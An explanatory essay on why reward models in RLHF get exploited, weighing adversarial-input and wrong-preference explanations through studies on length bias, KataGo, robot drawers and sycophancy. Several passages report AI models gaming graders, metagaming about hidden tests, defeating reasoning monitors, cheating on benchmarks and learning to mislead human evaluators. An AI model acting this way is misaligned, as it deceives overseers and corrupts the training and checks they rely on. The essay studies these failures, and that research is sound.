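# Reward-model exploitation: attack on a sound preference concept, or sign of a wrong one

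## How a reward model can be exploited, and the two explanations

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, a prediction of how much people would like the answer. Developers use this number as a training signal, adjusting a language model (called the policy in reinforcement learning) so that its answers score higher. At first the answers improve, but if training continues long enough, the scores tend to keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, or reward-model exploitation.

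Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a policy to write short stories, using a reward model that had learned from people's choices between stories. By the end of training, almost all of the policy's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward model's score kept rising, but the policy's score on an outside benchmark of creative writing peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8.

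A case like this has two possible explanations. The reward model may have had a roughly correct idea of what readers like, and training against it produced unusual text for which that idea fails. Or the reward model may have learned some other preference from its data, one that happened to match readers' choices on ordinary stories, and training only exposed the difference.

Reward models of this kind are less central than they were. For mathematics and programming, developers now mostly use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer or runs the code. These rewards remain reliable through much longer training. But a program can check little in counselling or fiction. Developers can write rubrics for such tasks and have a language model grade against them, but, as Baldo and colleagues argue, a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. Developers therefore still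 use learned reward models for open-ended work.

### From comparisons to a score

Two OpenAI papers gave the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), much of its present form. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used it to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used it to build InstructGPT, a model that follows general instructions. Both teams began with a network that predicts the next word of ordinary text, and fine-tuned it on examples that people had written.

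Annotators then compare answers, because most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. Ouyang's team hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. To make the reward model, developers replace the final layer of a language model with one that outputs a number.

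To turn choices into numbers, nearly everyone uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are two answers, and $r$ is the score. The chance that an annotator prefers one answer to the other depends only on the difference between their scores, which the function $\sigma$ converts into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

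Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. It does so by minimising this loss, in which $y_w$ now stands for the answer the annotator chose:

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice, averaged over all pairs. A pair's loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the other and 2.13 if it scores it two points below, so confident mistakes raise the average a lot.

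The loss does not fully determine the scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that the loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Ouyang's team set it so that the annotators' own written answers averaged zero. The loss also covers only the pairs in the dataset, so the score for an answer unlike any of them depends on how the network extrapolates.

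On ordinary answers, reward models predict annotators' choices about as well as one could ask, given how often annotators disagree. Ouyang's annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a test that split the annotators into groups, reward models predicted the choices of annotators whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other annotators 69.6% of the time. Those figures describe the reference distribution, the ordinary answers on which developers train and test the reward model. As a policy is trained, its answers move outside that distribution.

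### From a score to a policy

The last step is to train the policy to score well, and developers usually hold it on a leash while they do so. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

which reads: make the average score of the policy $\pi$ as high as possible, less a charge for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. KL divergence measures the distance and $\beta$ sets the price. In practice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the program estimates the charge token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), from the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give to it. Stiennon's team gave two reasons for the charge. It keeps the policy from collapsing into a single way of answering, and it keeps the answers close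 to the kind that the reward model saw in training. The second reason already concedes that the scores are not to be trusted far from home.

A developer can also use the reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n, the developer draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. This is a search too, though a milder one when n is small. Liu and colleagues warn that a larger n makes it easier to find answers that score highly because of the reward model's mistakes.

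Both methods optimize for high scores, whether or not the outputs deserve them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, states that with a learned reward, exploiting the reward model is part of the policy's training objective. Stiennon's team saw this effect early, when they trained a range of policies against one reward model under progressively looser KL penalties and asked annotators to judge the summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries, but more made them worse while the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with what people preferred.

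### Exploits, overoptimization and adversarial inputs

The reward should track the *intended preference*, which is what people would want if they were fully informed and had reflected. The *labelled preference* is what annotators choose when they compare answers.

An *exploit* is an answer that the reward model scores far above its worth by the intended preference, such as the off-topic galactic story. Some exploits look harmless until they are repeated. In a second experiment, Baldo and colleagues trained a policy for clinical counselling, and the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, which would be tiresome from a counsellor. Quality on the benchmark still rose and then fell when the team also trained the policy on conversations of up to four replies, with the earlier ones included in the reward model's input. The team tried this because the reward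 model had been scoring one reply at a time, so its scores might not have reflected the repetition.

*Overoptimization* is the stage of training or selection at which the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls. In the first counselling run, the policy reached 3.69 on a benchmark of mental-health conversations before overoptimization began. Its benchmark score had fallen to 3.37 by the last step, when the reward model's score was at its highest.

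An *adversarial input* is an input, found by search, that makes a model err badly even though the model is right on ordinary inputs. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy solely to find such inputs. They found that one leading reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt.

The term "adversarial input" implies that the reward model is right on ordinary inputs. "Exploit" does not, so it is the better word while the cause is in dispute.

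### Splitting the excess score

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a broad survey, define a "proxy gap": the true objective minus the reward that training uses. That is enough to say that something has gone wrong. It does not locate the fault, because annotators stand between the true objective and the reward model, and the error can enter on either side of them. Written as an excess, with the reward model's score first, the gap divides like this:

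$$r_{\text{model}} - r_{\text{intended}} = \underbrace{\big(r_{\text{model}} - r_{\text{labelled}}\big)}_{\text{model gap}} + \underbrace{\big(r_{\text{labelled}} - r_{\text{intended}}\big)}_{\text{label gap}}$$

Take an exploit that is worth 2 by the intended preference. Annotators, if someone showed it to them, would rate it at 5, perhaps because it sounds authoritative. The reward model gives it 9. The excess is 7, made up of a model gap of 4 and a label gap of 3. (All three numbers have to be on one scale with one zero point, for the reason given above. The unit is the one in the Bradley-Terry formula, so for the intended preference one has to imagine an annotator who knows everything relevant and has thought it over.)

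The two gaps cause errors in different comparisons. When the exploit is compared with a plainer answer that is worth 6 and that annotators and the reward model both score 6, annotators would choose the plainer answer, 6 to 5, but the reward model ranks the exploit higher, 9 to 6. This error comes from the reward model's failure to predict the annotators. If the plainer answer is instead worth 4 and both score it 4, annotators also choose the exploit, 5 to 4, although on reflection people would want the plainer answer, 4 to 2. A reward model that predicted annotators perfectly would still get this second comparison wrong.

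In the same example, how often the exploit appears also depends on the strength of the search. Liu and colleagues give the policy that solves the KL objective exactly, which multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose ordinary answers to the prompt score 2, the exploit scores 7 more, and the starting model would produce the exploit once in a million tries. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy produces it about once in 900 answers. With $\beta = 0.5$, it produces it more than half the time. Best-of-n with n = 100 would find it on roughly one prompt in ten thousand. A reward model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a policy will fare against it, because, as Liu and colleagues stress, what counts is the error at the answers the optimizer picks.

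The label gap is always a concept error, meaning a lasting difference between what the reward model rewards and the intended preference. It exists before any optimization because it is in the labels the model is trained to match. Annotators' random mistakes tend to average out over many labels, but a shared taste for authoritative tone does not, and the better the reward model learns from the labels, the more faithfully it reproduces that taste. Annotators may also merely slip when they meet a very strange answer, but training still treats their verdict as the truth, so a systematic slip becomes part of what the reward model is supposed to learn.

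Stiennon et al. report that in an earlier summarization project, annotators thought the final policy's summaries were good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. Ouyang et al. say their procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their annotators and themselves, rather than to "human values" in general. They add that the annotators did not write the prompts and could misread what a user had wanted.

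The two explanations differ over the model gap, the 4 in the example. The first is that the reward model learned the annotators' preference but made an error on an input unlike anything in its data. Bukharin and colleagues say their attacks work because the human-labelled examples are few and don't cover the range of things a policy can write, so the reward model fails on what is new. The second explanation is that the reward model learned something else that agreed with the annotators on the training pairs. Suppose annotators want a summary to cover the important points, and in most pairs the longer summary covers more of them. A network that had learned "covers more" and a network that had learned "is longer" would make nearly the same predictions and have nearly the same loss. They would disagree about a long summary full of padding, which a policy might start to write.

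Stiennon's team tested their reward model on summaries that no policy had optimized. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model preferred the correct version 97.2% of the time, which a model that measured only length would be unlikely to do. But when annotators had improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for human judges. So it had learned much of what the annotators cared about, but it also favored longer summaries before any policy was optimized against it. This mixture may well be the usual case. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) criticize standard reward models both for returning one overconfident score where human preference is uncertain and for relying on spurious correlations.

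Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, made a similar distinction in a forum comment under *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. He wrote that if RLHF fails, the annotators may have rewarded the wrong thing, for instance because the policy fooled them; the reward model may have failed to predict the annotators' judgement; or the training may have produced a capable policy that pursues something other than the reward. The first failure belongs to the label gap and the second to the model gap. The third is a separate problem, since it could arise even with a perfect reward model. Gleave found all three plausible and saw no particular reason to worry less about failed predictions than about the others. In the same exchange, he described adversarial examples as an important special case of a reward model failing to generalise to what a human would say. Since they are only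 a special case, his category of failed predictions can include wrong concepts as well as slips.

The term "reward hacking" has no settled meaning. Gleave used it for the model gap. The person he was arguing with used it only for fooled annotators, and called the model gap poor sample efficiency, meaning that the reward model needs too many human labels to get things right.

### Why the diagnosis matters

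The two explanations lead to different fixes. If the reward model is roughly right but errs on rare inputs, it makes sense to harden it by collecting the inputs it misjudged and retraining it on them with correct labels. It also makes sense to limit the search with a higher $\beta$, a smaller n, or early stopping, so that the reward model only has to be right about the outputs the policy actually produces. If the reward model has learned length in place of coverage, these limits do little more than delay the problem, because a tightly constrained policy still drifts towards length. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that, for any faulty reward, a KL penalty limits the damage but "does not repair the proxy itself". Repairing it would take data that separates length from coverage, such as many pairs where the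 shorter summary is better.

If the fault lies in the label gap, more comparisons from the same annotators under the same instructions will only reinforce the error, so the labels have to change. After the earlier trouble with summaries, Stiennon's team trained their annotators in detail, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices, until the annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

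In practice, it is hard to tell which explanation is right from whether a remedy works. Baldo and colleagues took the exploits from their counselling run, built about 15,000 new pairs in which the exploiting reply was the rejected one, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, against 78.48% for the old one. A policy trained against it also ended in overoptimization, mostly through different exploits. Both explanations fit this result, since there may always be more rare inputs that cause slips, or the new pairs may have removed some symptoms of a wrong concept without changing the concept.

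## The view that a roughly right preference model is being attacked

A reward model may have learned roughly what people prefer and still be easy to exploit. Adam Gleave and his colleagues at FAR.AI make the best case for this in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. They argue that every neural network doing a non-trivial task probably has inputs on which it fails badly, and that training a policy on a reward model's scores rewards the policy for finding them. If they are right, developers should expect exploits even when a reward model has learned human preferences well, so an exploit on its own would be weak evidence that the model had learned something else.

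The claim about neural networks rests on years of evidence. In 2013, researchers described tiny changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. Nearly ten years later, one of the best defences could guarantee correct answers on 77.8% of test images if the change was very small, but on only 54.6% if it was three times as large, though still invisible to people. The best classifier was right on 91.0% of unaltered images. By then, researchers had found similar weaknesses in language models, robot controllers and game-playing programs. Gleave's team knew of no system that had withstood a well-resourced attack, except on trivial problems such as tic-tac-toe, which a program can play perfectly.

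According to the post, reward models still gave high scores to gibberish even when developers kept retraining them on fresh human feedback, and developers needed a KL penalty to keep the policy from producing it.

### Ability and incentive

Gleave's team treats a reward model as one kind of *helper*, a network that developers use to train or check their main system. The risk of exploitation depends on the main system's ability to exploit the helper and its incentive to do so. Ability grows with the computing power available to search for exploits and with access to the helper. From least to most useful, access can mean knowing roughly what kind of test to expect, submitting inputs and seeing the scores, or reading the helper's weights. Incentive depends on whether fooling the helper improves the main system's results in training. The system doesn't have to want anything, because a training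 algorithm that strengthens whatever scored well is enough to create the incentive.

The post rates several methods by its authors' own judgement:

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitating a model that consults copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
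| Auditing a system with a separate tool | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Reinforcement learning on a reward model creates a strong incentive to exploit the reward model's mistakes, because training directly increases the score. A model that learns by imitation gains nothing from a helper's mistakes, because training only pushes it to match the examples. Audits fall in between, because developers who adjust a training run and try again whenever an audit goes badly are selecting for systems that pass the audit.

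Google tries to keep this incentive low for the monitors that read its models' written reasoning. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's safety report: "we avoid training directly against our monitors". The stated aim is to keep the reasoning useful for spotting misaligned behaviour.

### The attack on KataGo

The main evidence for this view comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations.

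The team chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Resisting an opponent is the whole task in Go, and KataGo learned by playing against itself, so any weakness that was easy to find would have made it lose games during training.

Researchers froze KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary started with random weights and played against stronger and stronger versions of KataGo. It could not read the weights of KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position, and it did so to predict KataGo's replies while planning its own moves.

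An early adversary, trained with only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It lured KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The team blocked this trick with a rule about passing and trained another adversary, using 14.0% of KataGo's training compute. This one won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, which already makes it much stronger than the best human players. At ten million steps, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

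Yet the adversary is bad at Go. A novice who co-wrote the paper beat it, and it ranked at about a novice's level on a public server.

In a typical game, the adversary opened with poor moves, and KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning passed 90% before the tenth move. The adversary then placed a small block of stones that, by normal standards, could not survive. KataGo surrounded the block with stones that joined into a ring, and over more than a hundred moves the adversary encircled that ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won easily with a move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere, and lost the ring and the game. In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses one move before the capture.

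David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that such programs have trouble judging a group that loops around and connects to itself. The team tested positions with and without a complete ring. In one position, they broke the ring by changing the colour of a single stone. This moved the score by at most a point and left the best moves the same, but the evaluations of many versions of KataGo changed dramatically.

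Rings like this are very rare in normal games, so self-play had seldom penalised KataGo for misjudging them. KataGo's skill was real but limited to the positions that come up when strong players face each other. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, even though a novice beats the adversary. General strength therefore does not protect a program against inputs found by search.

A reward model has worse training data than KataGo had. KataGo could generate as many games as its developers had the compute for, each with a definite result, while a reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons on which annotators often disagree. Since playing well in ordinary games did not protect KataGo from attack, it would be surprising if good accuracy on ordinary answers protected a reward model.

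Giving a model more computation when it makes a judgement helps, but only up to a point. The team tested ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move after 1,600 steps of search. With 500,000 steps, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games it had lost while searching a million steps per move, even a billion steps did not produce the right move. A language model that reasons at length before grading an answer may likewise become harder to fool but still be exploitable.

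Other results from the same paper fit the view less well. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it, without a computer's help, to win 14 of 15 games against a top bot on a public server. He also won when the bot started with nine extra stones, an enormous advantage. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. So the fault is a systematic error about a whole class of positions, shared by different programs. One could reasonably call that a flaw in KataGo's concept of a safe group. The FAR.AI post concedes that in most adversarial examples so far, the system seems to be "fundamentally misunderstanding something about the world". If KataGo is the example of a "roughly right" reward model, then "roughly right" has to mean right about nearly everything that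 ordinarily comes up, but possibly deeply wrong about a few other things.

### Blind search and policies that reason about their graders

In this view, an attack on the reward model doesn't require an opponent with a plan, although the word "adversarial" suggests one. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both favour outputs that score highly, whether or not they deserve to. This selects for the reward model's errors even if the policy contains no information about the reward model.

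A capable policy could also work out what its grader is likely to reward and write that. The KataGo adversary does something partly similar. It predicts its victim's moves, but only by running a copy of the victim's network.

With blind search, training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy produces it by chance, so a short training run may never find a very rare one. A policy that reasoned about its grader could find that exploit directly.

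In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained small policies against reward models and measured how far quality fell. They used a classification of how measures fail once they become targets, which calls a failure "adversarial" only if the policy actively manipulates the measure. They thought their models were "not powerful enough" to do that. Quality fell anyway, so a policy can overoptimize a reward model without actively manipulating it. They also warned that the regularities they had found might break down once models could manipulate their graders.

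By 2026, developers were reporting models that reason about their graders. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied a stretch of the o3 model's training that came before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task as described. It became more common during this stretch, both on safety tests and on difficult engineering tasks. The share of safety-test samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one coding task, the model considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround for the requirements. The model also increasingly searched its working environment for a grader it assumed was there. More recent training runs showed the same trend. But successful reward hacking remained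 very rare across the training tasks, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya stress that metagaming is not harmful in itself.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon has abilities that would help a policy game its grader. Mowshowitz writes in his review of Google's safety report that the model shows much more awareness of being evaluated than its predecessors. He adds that it can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, though this hurts its performance on hard tasks.

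A model could write about graders without acting on what it writes, so some researchers have checked whether its beliefs affect what it does. *Why do models task game*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended on its beliefs about oversight, how capable the grader was, and whether it would get points for partial success. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training tasks it could find. That model cheated on benchmarks but still refused an ordinary user's request for help with a terrorist plot. Anthropic could get it to comply by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

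These reports are strong evidence that models sometimes exploit graders knowingly. They are weaker evidence about reward models, because the graders in them are mostly tests, programs or graders the model only assumes exist, rather than networks trained on human comparisons.

Deliberate gaming would not clearly support the idea of a roughly right reward model either. To aim at a mistake without trial and error, a policy must be able to predict it. It might predict that graders like long answers or a confident tone, but it could hardly predict that a particular nonsense string would score well. The easiest mistakes to predict are lasting biases, which are errors in the reward model's concept of what people prefer.

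### Whether the lesson carries over from Go

The main objection to using Go as evidence is that Go has an exact rule for who has won. KataGo's developers gave it this rule, and its network learned to estimate the chance of winning. When KataGo loses a ring of stones and with it the game, the estimate was clearly wrong and the target was clearly right. A reward model has to learn the target itself from examples, and people may disagree about the right score for a strange answer. Go therefore shows that a program can misjudge its progress towards a known goal, but it doesn't show whether a reward model learned the right goal.

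Whether KataGo lost to the adversary that made it pass too early depends on the scoring rule. The adversary won under a rule for computer Go, in which its stray stones inside KataGo's territory prevented KataGo from counting that territory. Human players normally agree to remove hopeless stones before they count, and under that rule KataGo would probably have won. KataGo was trained and set up to use the computer rule, so the loss stands. With human preferences, there is often no agreed rule to settle such a case.

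The best reply is that many exploits can be recognised without an exact rule. No annotator would prefer gibberish, or an answer that only repeats the prompt, to a sensible answer, so a reward model that scores these highly has failed by any reasonable standard. In less obvious cases, developers can show annotators the exploit and ask whether they prefer it, which exposes any model gap. Annotators are a poor check on the label gap, because their own judgement is in doubt there.

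The lack of an exact rule for what people prefer also makes exploits more likely. A Go program with an exact target and a vast supply of games still had a weakness that a novice-level player could exploit, so we should expect more weaknesses in a reward model, which has to infer its target from people's choices. The Go result is therefore a good argument that reward models will have exploits.

The KataGo analogy is weaker as an argument that the reward model is otherwise right. KataGo beats the best human players under a rule that everyone can check, which is evidence, independent of the attack, that it understands Go. The nearest equivalent for a reward model is that it predicts annotators' choices on ordinary answers, but a model that had learned to reward length rather than completeness in summaries could predict those choices almost as well.

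## The view that the reward model learned the wrong preference

Any finite set of comparisons fits many different preferences, and training a reward model selects one of them. According to this view, a reward model that scores an exploit highly is correctly applying the preference it learned, but that preference was already wrong before the policy produced any output.

A reward model that has learned to prefer length can predict annotators' choices almost as well as one that has learned to prefer completeness. Suppose that the longer summary is also the more complete one in 95% of pairs, and that annotators pick the more complete summary 73% of the time. A model that had learned completeness would predict 73% of their choices. A model that had learned length would be right 73% of the time on those pairs and 27% of the time on the rest, or 70.7% overall. The 2.3-point difference is smaller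 than the drop Ouyang's team saw when they tested their reward models on new annotators. With enough data, the pairs in which the shorter summary is more complete would count against length, but they are few and noisy, and length is much easier for a network to compute than completeness.

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), a primary cause of reward hacking is that reward models pick up attributes that accompany approval without causing it, such as length, formatting and agreement with the user. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because a reward model has to compress everything people care about into one number, and it keeps the features that are easiest to represent. Very different answers can then get the same score, and training pushes the policy towards whichever is easiest to produce.

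The wrong preference can come from the reward model, when it latches on to such a correlate of quality, or from the labels themselves.

### Length and apologies

Length is the best-known correlate of quality. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on three kinds of comparisons: human judgements of long answers to general questions (the WebGPT dataset), upvotes on Stack Exchange, and synthetic preferences between replies in a conversation. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens during training.

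To find out how much of the rise in score came from length, the team sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. Gains within bins made up only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on the conversations, and 53% on Stack Exchange. The 2% is unreliable because the trained policy's answers were so much longer that few bins held answers from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the WebGPT figure was 15%.

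Singhal's team then dropped the reward model and rewarded the policy only for getting close to a target length. On WebGPT, language models standing in for annotators chose this policy's answers over the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained on the real reward model. In the other two settings, the length reward did slightly better than the reward model. The language-model judges may be biased towards long answers, but length alone doesn't explain their choices. When the team took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, those answers were even longer than the length-trained policy's, yet the judges chose them only 48% of the time. The team also grants that length may be legitimate to reward, since longer answers can be more informative.

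The labels make this a good case for the view. Annotators chose the longer WebGPT answer only 55.7% of the time. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward model's score had a correlation of 0.72 with length, so length accounted for roughly half of the variation in score. Annotators' fondness for length can't easily explain that. The team found that the reward models had trouble learning from most of the training pairs and gave the two answers nearly equal scores. The few confident predictions mostly followed length, including the wrong ones. The reward model had failed to learn most of what the annotators cared about, and length was a large part of what it did learn.

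The team also tried to remove the bias by discarding pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, this eliminated the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Some of that drop may be due to the smaller dataset. On Stack Exchange, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, but a policy trained on the new reward model wrote shorter answers than the starting model, and the judges preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57% of the time. Separating length from quality in the data did correct the preference in that case. On the synthetic conversations, balancing barely changed the correlation.

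Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a similar failure with apologies. Their reward model learned during training to give high scores to answers that contained an apology, and the policy kept exploiting this until its own training collapsed. The paper gives no figures and doesn't say where the pattern came from. One plausible source is safety data, in which the better answer to a dangerous request often starts with "I'm sorry". *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lists apologies followed by refusals among its examples of reward hacking and calls them overly cautious.

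Huang's team blames limited training data and the policy's drift away from it, which is close to the attack view. But an apology is not a rare input. The team keeps updating part of the reward model as the policy trains, using the policy's internal states and pairs of the answers that the reward model has just scored highest and lowest. This adds no information about what people want, and a reward model that ranked an apology first would learn to keep doing so. Yet the method raised win rates on a chat benchmark by 5.2% to 8.0%, so what the reward model had learned about people was probably not the only problem.

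### The wrong drawer

Some readers do like longer answers or apologies, so it is debatable whether the reward model learned the wrong preference in these cases. A robotics experiment is less open to debate, because the robot either opens the right drawer or doesn't.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, trained robot policies against Robometer, a reward model that uses eight video frames and a written instruction to estimate the probability that the robot has done the task. In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to open the middle of three drawers by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. If the robot failed at the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the team counted a *wrong-object failure*. They took these counts from the simulator's records, which were not part of Robometer's input.

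The starting policy opened the right drawer in 17.2% of runs and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Training against Robometer raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. When the team instead rewarded the policy for what the simulator recorded, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

A developer would have had little warning. One common check on a reward model is how often it scores a random success above a random failure. On the starting policy's runs, Robometer did so 85% of the time. That figure is an average over two kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are:

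$$0.85 \approx 0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91$$

Wrong-object failures made up about 17% of all failures, and Robometer scored a success above one of these only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. In most other failures, the robot made little progress, and Robometer easily distinguished those from successes. Success also rose during training, which is the other common check.

Robometer's developers also published a training recipe that ends a run as soon as the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. Luo's team applied this threshold to a separate set of drawer runs, from policies that could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of movement noise. The estimate passed 0.6 in 73% of the successes and 89% of the wrong-object failures.

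Successes and wrong-object failures rose together because Robometer scored both well above the average run. On the starting policy's runs, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all runs together 0.32. The exact solution of the KL objective implies that mild optimization makes any outcome that scores above average more common. The policy therefore moved away from runs in which the robot made no progress and towards runs in which it opened a drawer, whether the right one or the wrong one. Under strong optimization, the highest scores matter most. In some cases wrong-object failures had the highest scores, and success fell, as in ordinary overoptimization.

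When the team changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that had opened the middle one. It had apparently learned to reward opening a drawer, largely regardless of which one. These runs came from the starting policy, before anyone had optimized a policy against Robometer.

The error existed before training, so the team could predict its effects. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two starting positions, largely regardless of which cube was used. The team predicted that training would make the robot stack the decoy more often in one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. The drawer result also held on a real robot arm, where wrong-object failures were 8.3%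 for the starting policy, 24.2% after training against Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's records.

Gentler optimization only slowed the growth of wrong-object failures. Changing the images given to Robometer worked, although it left the model no better at telling drawers apart. After each run, the simulator returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its original place and rendered the images again, so pulling the wrong drawer no longer earned any reward. Success then rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-object failures barely changed.

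Robometer was systematically wrong on one in seven of the starting policy's runs, which doesn't fit the attack view that the reward model is right on ordinary inputs and fails on rare ones. One can object that the fault lies more in Robometer's vision than in its concept of the task, since models that combine images and text often handle spatial terms badly, and that it judges robots, so it has no disputed human tastes to learn.

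### When the labels are wrong

A reward model can also learn a wrong preference by predicting its annotators well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips looked better. OpenAI's post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This fooled the annotators, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have scored the trick highly. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped annotators judge depth.

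*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports the same kind of failure with text. The researchers trained language models with ordinary RLHF, with no reward designed to encourage deception, and compared people's verdicts with known correct answers in 150 hours of human testing. After training, people's false positive rate (how often they accepted a wrong answer as right) rose by 24% on question answering and 18% on programming. So the label gap can grow during training. Annotators have weaknesses too, and a policy can learn to exploit them even through a reward model that predicts the annotators correctly.

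Much of the evidence on labels concerns *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe how the answers in 15,000 pairs differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a statistical model to predict annotators' choices from these features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model Anthropic had trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, but annotators also rewarded truthfulness.

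Sharma's team then optimized answers against the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. When the team altered the reward model's input so that the user explicitly asked for truthful answers, best-of-n sampling gave more truthful answers than it did with the normal input. The reward model could evidently detect truthful answers better than its ordinary scores suggested.

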